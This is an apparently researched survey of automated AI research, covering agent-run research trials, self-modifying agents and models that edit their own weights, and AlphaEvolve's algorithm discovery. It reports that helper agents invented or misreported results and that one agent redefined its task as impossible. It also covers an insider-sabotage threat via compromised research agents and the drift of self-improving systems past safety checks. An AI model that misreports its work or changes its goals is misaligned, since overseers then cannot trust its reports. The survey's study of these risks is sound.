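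In a test of the same approach on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The training data contained only about 2,400 examples. But Claude Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, and good behaviour on ten known failures is a small part of what a developer needs.

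Both studies deal with problems in which a failed method gets a low score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably judge much of alignment research. Agents could therefore produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. Success on problems like those in the two studies does little to answer that worry, because it comes from the part of the field where mistakes are easiest to catch.

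### Shadow evaluations

To test open-ended research without relying on blind peer review, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the main research question from a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their answer. The agent cannot have learned the findings in training or look them up online. The reviewers have also spent months on the problem.

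They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can separate a language model's "persona" (its stable patterns of behaviour) into individual traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was about a type of AI model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differs from the examples they were given. The task was to design a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy falls, but not when the data changes harmlessly.

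Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, a separate allowance for experiments on specialised chips, its own computer and full web access. It could start other agents, one of which acted as a reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The original deadline was five days. Each agent submitted a draft that its own reviewer had rated a "weak reject", so the organisers gave them another day. The organisers also fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice about the research.

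The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen objected that the detector paper concluded that no useful signal existed because a few signals from inside the model had failed.

The agents handled the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix. The reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. They also noted a few minor findings of interest.

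The agents went wrong when those first ideas ran into trouble. The persona agent had planned to spend up to 48 hours exploring three methods, but stopped after five hours when the first gave basic positive results. The detector agent considered six approaches and discarded all of them within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It had tested them on data with artificial changes, and those tests were too weak to justify giving up. It then changed the goal, arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not exist.

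More criticism did not get the agents to abandon a failed approach. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They could have started again with a helper agent that knew nothing of the failed approach, but they rarely used helpers this way. Both agents also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that was more lenient than the others.

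Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000 budgets. They also lost track of instructions, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents are bad at estimating how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case.

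To check whether the scaffold had caused the weaknesses, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold OpenAI built for its own models. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left for testing the most promising one or writing the paper. It improved by finding a real dataset in which the data had changed over time, but otherwise showed nearly all the same weaknesses.

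Two research questions are a very small sample, and both came from one kind of work, experimental papers for a top conference. The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew a machine had written the papers, or because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. No human researcher from outside the projects attempted the questions in six days, so the scores don't show how far the agents fell short of a person under the same limits. The instructions also required the agents to produce a paper and gave them no option to report that the work had failed.

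In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the organisers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, and that this could influence how they do the research. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and published most of the records. Biased reviewing also cannot explain the agents' unspent budgets, overlong papers or failure to satisfy their own reviewer. These results make it hard to believe that the agents were close to publishable work, but they are much weaker evidence about how often agents would fail across AI research as a whole.

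### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has evidence that seems to point the other way. From sessions in early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, it picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

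Those figures do not show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. Anthropic itself says this was not a like-for-like comparison. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. To illustrate, if researchers made a poor choice at one moment in ten, all other moments resembled the second set, and the 20% applied to Mythos Preview, that model would win about 24% of the time overall (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence that the models' judgement is improving, since it compares models on the same moments, though a Claude model did the judging.

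The two results are compatible. A model can often suggest a better next step when a person has chosen a poor one, and still do badly when running a project for six days. In Anthropic's test, people had already chosen the problem and done the work leading up to each decision. The model made one suggestion and didn't have to deal with the results. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to recover from their own mistakes.

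Models may be better at judging work from outside than at changing course themselves. Claude did fairly well at spotting a better direction in somebody else's session. In the shadow evaluations, the reviewing agent, which hadn't seen the project's history, found many of the real faults in each paper, but the agent in charge of the project then failed to act on them. The evidence for this is thin, though, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

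The disagreement is over how much skill at choosing the next step contributes to running a whole investigation. Anthropic describes everyday research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next, so better individual choices should eventually add up to the ability to run an investigation. In the shadow evaluations, the agents made many sensible small corrections, such as rerunning experiments and adding checks, but continued with an approach they should have dropped. If that pattern holds in larger samples, improvement on single steps will overstate progress on whole projects.

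Newer models might also do better. Anthropic's 64% came from Mythos Preview, while the shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

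## Research workflows whose results improve the system doing the research

When an agent in PostTrainBench makes a small model better at mathematics, the agent does not get better at post-training. The same is true of most of the tests described so far. The feedback that Good described requires research that improves the system doing the research.

A workflow is recursive if the output of one round does the work of the next. For example, an agent might write a better tool for editing code and then use it to make its next improvement.

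In autoresearch, an experiment the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026, an agent edits a small script that trains a small language model. The agent runs each new version and keeps the change if the trained model scores better. The gains accumulate because each round starts from the best script so far. But the process is not recursive, because the script is not part of the agent and the model proposing the changes stays the same. It would become recursive if the improved script trained the model that runs the agent.

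Some systems change themselves only once, or return to the original version before each new attempt, so their self-modification is not recursive. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems that then do the same, requires much more than a recursive workflow. One better editing tool is enough to make a workflow recursive, even if people still choose the goal, supply the model and decide what counts as an improvement. The gains can also shrink from round to round, so recursion alone does not mean progress speeds up.

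Even when the new version of a system takes over the next round of research, it may do no better than the original would have. Researchers can check this with a second run in which the original version makes all the improvements. If the results are just as good, handing the work to newer versions didn't help.

### Rewriting the scaffold

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would change its own code only after proving the change beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

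A run starts with an archive containing one simple agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, a program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its code to create a new agent. The program then tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

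After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best one. The improvements also carried over to another model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model used in the SWE-bench run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% and the best one 59.5%.

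These are old models, so the comparisons matter more than the scores. When the first agent did all the rewriting, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving themselves. Progress was also worse without the archive, because one bad change held back everything after it. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

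The language model, the benchmark and the rule for picking parents stayed the same throughout. A better scaffold helps a model use the abilities it has, but doesn't train new ones into it. The rule for picking parents also assumes that the agents with the best scores will have the best offspring. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while working on a task.

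The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on a fixed procedure for turning test results into an instruction about what to improve. Its designers wrote this procedure for coding agents, for which improving at the task and improving at self-modification are largely the same. Getting better at reviewing papers does not similarly make an agent better at modifying itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore makes the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code.

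Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, about as much as the original system. Their score at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from zero to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing reviewing agent. The starting score is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. In a third task, the agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, and their score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

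When the original meta agent did all the rewriting, the median score stayed at zero on paper review and reached only 0.213 on the robot task. But when researchers adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure to each task by hand, it scored 59% on paper review and 0.348 on the robot task, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' results. So far, editable improvement procedures have saved people the work of writing them by hand, but they haven't clearly outperformed handwritten ones.

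The researchers also moved hyperagents from the paper and robot tasks to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports a gain of 0.630 after 50 rounds, compared with zero for the initial meta agent. The hyperagents had built a memory and a way to track performance across generations, which are useful for almost any task. The result is fairly good evidence that a system can get better at improving, although some of the gap may again come from answers in the wrong format. When the rewriting continued on the new task, the transferred hyperagents kept a higher median score, but the difference was no longer significant.

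The language model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed, and in the main experiments so did the rule for picking parents. In an early trial, the system could edit that rule, and it found rules that beat random selection but not the hand-written one. *Hyperagents* does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

### Writing the training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method that changes the model itself by having it write its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes five lists of statements that follow from it. For each list, an ordinary training program adjusts the model's weights using those statements, and the adjusted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop then trains the model to write lists more like the one that led to the best answers.

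The outer loop is recursive, since a model trained on its most useful lists writes the lists for the next round. Zweiger and colleagues ran it for two rounds of 50 passages each, using a model with 7 billion weights:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
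| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own statements, after two rounds | 47.0% |

Further rounds brought diminishing returns. In another experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, and its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%. The researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, which they had selected because the model could solve them with the right training settings.

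In the main experiments, the skill of writing useful training data carried over from round to round, but the facts in the passages did not. When Zweiger and colleagues kept each update and moved on to the next passage, the model gradually forgot the earlier ones. *STABLE* (2025) attributes this to SEAL accepting updates without any check, and adds a check that rejects or scales down updates that cause too much forgetting. People still supplied the passages, the questions and the training method.

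### Editing the weights directly

In SEAL, a training program changes the weights. In November 2026, several groups reported that language models could themselves choose and rewrite particular weights.

*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong et al., 2026) describes an experiment at MIT in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights. Astra traced the small model's failures in mathematics to one pattern of internal activity and removed that pattern from two layers by changing 0.016% of the weights. The small model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The experiment was not recursive, because Astra itself did not change.

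The small model was unusually easy to fix. It often got stuck repeating itself and failed to finish about 90% of its answers, so any edit that broke the repetition could raise its score sharply. Ling and colleagues retested a simpler edit that Astra had also published, and it did about as well as the best of 352 random edits. The stronger edit did far better than any of those. But Astra failed to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself.

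In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, edit itself. They gave the model its graded answers to practice problems and a workspace where it could read and change its weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit. The workspace blocked all the usual training methods.

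The model noticed that most of its lost marks came from answers that ran out of space, not from bad reasoning. In one session it compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers, and called the difference between the two averages *u*. It then weakened that pattern slightly in one layer:

*W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W*

Here *W* is a weight matrix that produces the layer's output, and *u* has length 1, so the formula removes 5% of the matrix's output in the direction of *u*. This edit raised accuracy on new problems by 1.1 points. The best edit was cruder, adding 0.5 to one kind of setting in every layer of a certain type, and it raised accuracy by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%.

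The 6.6 points came from one of eight sessions in which a program tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted three edits and withdrew in the other five sessions. Each submitted edit was better than the last, and Fan and colleagues stress that the model in use only improved. But every session started from the original weights, so the 6.6 points are the effect of one edit alone. If the sessions were independent, three results would come out in rising order by chance one time in six.

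Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the model until it solved nothing, and the undamaged model repaired it to 33.0% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for the original. That is impressive debugging, but one model was fixing another, as in the MIT experiment. Editing weights usefully seems to depend on the model's size. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit, the one with 4 billion withdrew its harmful edits, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

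Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, had a newer model of the same size, Qwen3.8-27B, edit itself. In each generation, the current model studies its right and wrong answers to 500 fresh problems and writes eight candidate edits in separate sessions. A program scores the candidates on 500 hidden problems and keeps the best one if it beats the current model. The edited model then writes the next eight candidates.

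Over five generations, accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, in steps of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and zero points. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the program picked the best of eight candidates on the same 500 problems every time. On another 500 problems not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, which is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000, with four answers to each problem. Zhang and Li give no significance test for this gain. They also report no run in which the original model wrote all the edits, so their results don't show that the edited models were better editors.

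*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) claims "recursive self-improvement by construction" for an agent of similar size that acts in an environment and edits its weights between periods of work. The agent rejected all but one of its edits, which reduced a habit that had wasted about a third of its steps in the record it studied. One lasting edit is very little evidence for the claim, since no later gain built on it.

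Ling and colleagues had Qwen3.5-0.8B edit its own weights, and compared an editor that used the edited weights with one that kept the originals. On average, the two did about equally well. With the edited weights, the best runs reached 62.2% on a set of school mathematics problems, up from 11.8%, and 32.2% on MATH500, up from 7.0%. Ordinary runs did much worse. The researchers had chosen three of the later MATH500 runs in advance as spot checks. Over the last eight rounds of those runs, one gained three points, one ended where it started, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%.

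The model showed little sign of understanding its edits. When its list of weights was in layer order, it made 62% of its valid edits in the first layer. The reason it output for one edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from the end of an answer to a practice problem. Random edits with the same budget did equally well on the school problems, though not on MATH500. A 27-billion-weight model with better tools might do more with its edited weights, so repeating the comparison at that size would be much more informative.

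### One generation of models building the next

Frontier developers run a much larger version of this loop. A developer's current model helps with the code, training data and experiments for the next model, which then takes over the same jobs, making the workflow recursive. People connect the steps, and each round takes months, compared with hours for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

In Anthropic's alignment experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The feedback loop would have been complete if Anthropic had then used that version to produce data for its own successor. Google's AlphaEvolve, a search system that runs on Gemini models, has made Gemini cheaper to train. Its feedback loop is complete when a Gemini model trained that way runs the next search.

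Some companies describe shorter loops. According to The Decoder, M2.7, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, reportedly improved its own training process over more than 100 autonomous rounds, and OpenAI said its coding model Codex 5.3 had significantly sped up its own development. Earlier versions of the models presumably did this work, since a model can't help build itself before it exists. Both claims are hard to evaluate without a comparison showing how development would have gone otherwise.

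Gains clearly accumulate from one generation of models to the next, but they also come from more chips, more data and people's ideas. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, found no systematic reporting on how much of each improvement traces back to ideas from AI systems, or on how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems direct. Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude leads measures who does the work, so a company could score highly on it while its best ideas still came from people.

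### What people still decide

Sarma and colleagues propose a taxonomy of activities that could contribute to recursive self-improvement. They conclude that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. With so little reporting, outsiders might not know if a company had such a system.

The experiments published in November do not overturn that conclusion. Read very literally, Zhang and Li's model does design its successor, since the edited model takes its place. But the edits make small changes to a model that people designed and trained, and nearly all of the successor's ability comes from that training. None of the systems chose its own goal or its own measure of success:

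| Workflow | What the next round inherits | What people fixed | Gains over rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | The training script | Agent, goal, score | Accumulate in the script only |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The scaffold | Language model, benchmark, selection rule | Accumulate |
| Hyperagents | The scaffold and improvement procedure | Language model, tasks, scoring, selection rule | Accumulate; no acceleration shown |
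| SEAL | Skill at writing training data | Passages, questions, training method | Mostly in the first two rounds |
| Self-editing by Fan and colleagues | Nothing | Problems, scoring, tools | Do not accumulate |
| Self-editing by Zhang and Li | The edited weights | Problems, scoring, limits on edits | Small; none in the fifth round |
| Self-editing by Ling and colleagues | The edited weights | Problems, scoring, types of edit | Accumulate in the best runs only |
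| Frontier developer | A new model | Goals, budget, decision to release | Accumulate; AI's share unknown |

At a frontier company, people decide whether a new model replaces the old one. In most of the academic experiments, an automatic test determined which changes were kept, although researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents in isolated environments and monitored them. An automatic test is easy to run and its results are hard to dispute, but it protects only the qualities it measures. Zhang and colleagues warn in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that if a benchmark leaves out safety, a self-improving system could drift further from its designers' intentions with each generation.

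Recursion also makes sabotage more serious. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents inside AI companies have an insider's access to code, data and models. An attacker who gained control of such an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build, and those systems might then help build their own successors.

Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every model that another model makes, after evaluating its safety and its performance on the task. Their experiments measured how many problems the edited model solved and how often it finished its answers. A reviewer would need to know much more, such as whether an edit that makes a model stop sooner also makes it skip checks or refuse fewer harmful requests.

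## Automated algorithm discovery

Automated algorithm discovery usually aims to improve something other than the system doing the search, unlike self-editing, in which a model looks for changes to itself. The target might be the procedure a computer uses to multiply matrices or the rule a data centre uses to share out its work.

### What an algorithm search consists of

An algorithm search needs a proposer that suggests candidate programs, a program space that defines which candidates it may suggest, and an automatic scorer that runs each candidate and returns a number. To find a faster way to sort lists, for example, a language model could propose short Python functions. The scorer would check that each function sorts a thousand test lists correctly, then time it. The fastest functions would go into the model's next prompt, and the cycle would repeat.

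Hyperparameter tuning also proposes and scores candidates, but it only picks values for settings that someone has listed in advance, so it can't produce a new procedure. Ordinary code generation has a proposer but no repeated search, since a coding assistant stops once it has written a function that works.

Compilers are harder to separate from automated algorithm discovery. Most apply fixed rules, but since the 1980s some researchers have worked on superoptimisation, which searches for the fastest program that does the same job as a given one. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) place Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve in this tradition. Unlike earlier systems, it uses a language model to propose changes, drawing on what the model learned in training.

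### Seven products instead of eight

Matrix multiplication is the standard example because people have worked on it for decades and a candidate method is easy to check. Each entry in the product of two 2×2 matrices is the sum of two products, so the four entries take eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. Suppose the first matrix, A, has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second, B, has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Below, a₁₂ is the entry in row 1 and column 2 of A.

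| Product | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 1 × (6 − 8) | −2 |
| p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | (1 + 2) × 8 | 24 |
| p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | (3 + 4) × 5 | 35 |
| p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | (2 − 4) × (7 + 8) | −30 |
| p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | (1 + 4) × (5 + 8) | 65 |
| p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 4 × (7 − 5) | 8 |
| p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | (3 − 1) × (5 + 6) | 22 |

Adding and subtracting these products gives the four entries of the answer:

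- top left: p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆ = 19
- top right: p₁ + p₂ = 22
- bottom left: p₃ + p₆ = 43
- bottom right: p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃ = 50

The usual method gives the same top-left entry, 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. Strassen's method uses one fewer multiplication but 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. This is not worthwhile for single numbers, but it is when the entries are themselves large matrices, because multiplying large matrices takes far more work than adding them.

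A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such matrices with seven block products, each of which takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64. Each further doubling in size multiplies the count by seven. Multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices therefore takes about *n*^2.807 multiplications (the exponent is log₂ 7), compared with *n*³ for the usual method.

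AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. When the method is applied recursively to larger n×n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as n to the power log₄ 48, or about 2.7925. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the usual method takes 68.7 billion multiplications, Strassen's takes 13.8 billion, and AlphaEvolve's takes 12.2 billion, 12% fewer than Strassen's.

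Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. Shmuel Winograd published one in 1968 that needs 48 for a 4×4 product, and Abraham Waksman published one in 1970 that needs 46. But they rely on *ab* being equal to *ba*, which isn't true for matrices in general, so they fail when the entries are blocks. Novikov and colleagues note in a footnote that such methods cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices. The lower exponent is therefore an advance on Strassen's, although a 4×4 product of ordinary numbers can be computed with fewer than 48 multiplications.

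Other objections to AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method concern number systems. In 2022 an earlier DeepMind system found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three or four ordinary multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed this drawback by changing coordinates to turn AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only fractions and the same number of multiplications. They also mention an earlier announcement of a similar result, which makes it less certain that AlphaEvolve was first.

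The practical gain is doubtful. Dumas and colleagues' first version needs about 10.84 × *n*^2.7925 operations, including additions. Strassen's original method needs about 7 × *n*^2.807, so the new one would need fewer only for matrices with more than about six trillion rows. Another version reduces the 10.84 to 7, but similar techniques also improve Strassen's method. In 2026, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* presented a version of the 48-product method with smaller errors.

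### From AlphaTensor to FunSearch

AlphaTensor found the 47-product method. DeepMind's researchers turned the search into a game in which each move adds one product and the player tries to finish in as few moves as possible, then trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning. For 5×5 matrices in the same arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the record to 96 products. Within the month, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵ is still not the end of the story* (2022) reduced it to 95.

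AlphaDev (2023) played a similar game in which the moves were basic processor instructions. It found shorter routines for sorting very small lists, and developers added them to a widely used C++ library. Each system needed a game designed for one kind of problem.

FunSearch, also from 2023, replaced the specialised player with a language model that rewrites a short Python function. It found larger examples of a mathematical object called a cap set, which is a set of points with no three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, extends this approach:

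| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | One function of up to 20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Candidates per search | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small; larger ones did not help | The strongest available helps |

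### How AlphaEvolve works

The user writes the scorer, supplies a first program, and marks the parts of the code that AlphaEvolve may change. The first program can be very crude, but it has to run. The system then repeats the same four steps.

AlphaEvolve first builds a prompt. It picks one earlier program to improve and several others for inspiration, and shows the language model their code and scores. The user can add equations, research papers or advice. A language model also suggests instructions for the prompt, and AlphaEvolve keeps and refines the useful ones, as it does with programs.

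Next, a language model proposes an edit by quoting a section of the old code and writing its replacement. The 2025 version used two Gemini models. The faster one produced most of the ideas, and the stronger one occasionally contributed a better one.

AlphaEvolve then runs the edited program through the scorer. To save computing power, it starts with small, easy tests and drops programs that do badly. Testing one candidate can still take around 100 hours of computing. The scorer may measure several things, such as speed and memory use. Novikov and colleagues found that using several measures often helped even when they cared about only one.

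Finally, the program and its scores go into a database that supplies the next prompt. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, the database keeps varied programs as well as the current best one. This design borrows from methods that maintain separate populations and preserve the best program of each of several types.

In the matrix problem, AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods. The program starts from random coefficients and adjusts them until the products add up to the right answer. Over 15 successive edits, AlphaEvolve added random noise to help the search explore and a penalty for coefficients far from whole or half numbers. The scorer then rounded the coefficients so the final method was exact. The evolved programs set new records for 14 matrix sizes but only matched the existing records for 3×3 and 5×5.

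Novikov and colleagues also switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On the matrix problem, results got worse when every prompt started from the same initial program, when prompts contained no background, and when the system used only a small language model. They ran each version just three times, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

### Results inside Google

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory may have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve wrote a seven-line function for ranking machines, using a simulator of past workloads. After testing the function on more recent workloads, Google deployed it across its data centres and reports that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Borg uses the function only to choose among machines that can run the job, so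 a bad function could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine.

AlphaEvolve also worked on a kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on an AI chip. The kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size using half of the shapes Google's engineers had collected, and the engineers tested it on the other half. The work took days instead of months, and the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule written by experts. This reduced Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

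In a third project, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for the attention mechanism by 32%. The scorer compared the new kernel's outputs with the original's on random inputs. This can miss rare errors, so experts confirmed that the code was correct for every possible input. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but another design tool later found the same saving independently.

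Google measured all of these gains itself, but it has good reason to be careful about code that runs in all its data centres. The kernel and scheduling results are also precise claims about systems in daily use.

### The trial on 67 mathematical problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The mathematician Terence Tao was one of the four researchers. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems, improved it on several, and failed to match it on others. The researchers described every problem they tried, including those they tried only briefly, so the results are more informative than a list of successes.

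AlphaEvolve usually wrote programs that search for a good object, such as a dense packing, within a fixed time. Each new program started from the best object found so far. Programs that explored widely tended to do well early on, and ones that made fine adjustments did better later. This approach saves money because one call to a language model can start a search through millions of candidates.

In a harder version, AlphaEvolve had to write one program that solved a problem at every size. For one geometric problem, it found a general construction in three dimensions. A second AI system proved that the construction worked, and a third turned that proof into a formal one. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for the third system, so the researchers checked it by hand.

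Preparing AlphaEvolve for a problem usually took no more than a few hours. On one easy problem, a cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars, though it needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. On a harder problem, the cheap model failed to find the most elaborate constructions. Adding some cheap models to an expensive one sometimes worked better than using the expensive one alone, perhaps because they produced different ideas.

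Expert advice made a large difference to AlphaEvolve's results. In one problem, the aim was to leave as many points as possible out of a set in a *q* × *q* grid while keeping a certain geometric property. Mathematicians knew how to leave out about *q*^1.5 points. Without being told this, AlphaEvolve left out only about *q* log *q*. If *q* is around 10,000, that is roughly a hundred thousand points instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. When the researchers told AlphaEvolve that *q*^1.5 was possible, but not how to achieve it, it quickly came close and eventually matched the known result.

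Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach but that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool when progress needs a deep new idea. AlphaEvolve can show that a better packing exists by producing one, but it can't prove that no better packing is possible.

### What 2026 added

Google DeepMind's review of AlphaEvolve's first year, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that engineers regularly use the system to design the next generation of AI chips, and that it found better rules for managing fast memory in two days, compared with months of work by people. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is far more than the 1% for Gemini, but Google DeepMind does not describe the starting point, and code that nobody has optimised much is easier to speed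 up. In July, Google opened the system to all its cloud customers (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026).

More mathematical records followed, mostly by small margins. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bounds of five Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network can get before certain patterns must appear in it. According to Znews' *Google gây sốc*, each bound rose by one, for example from 60 to 61, and some of the old records had stood for up to 20 years.

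Other groups have built open versions, so the method no longer depends on Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes another, SimpleTES, which set new records with an openly available language model. The same paper describes a move away from fixed rules for choosing which program to improve. In Meta-Harness, for example, a coding agent reads every earlier attempt and decides what to change next.

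### Discovering learning rules and architectures

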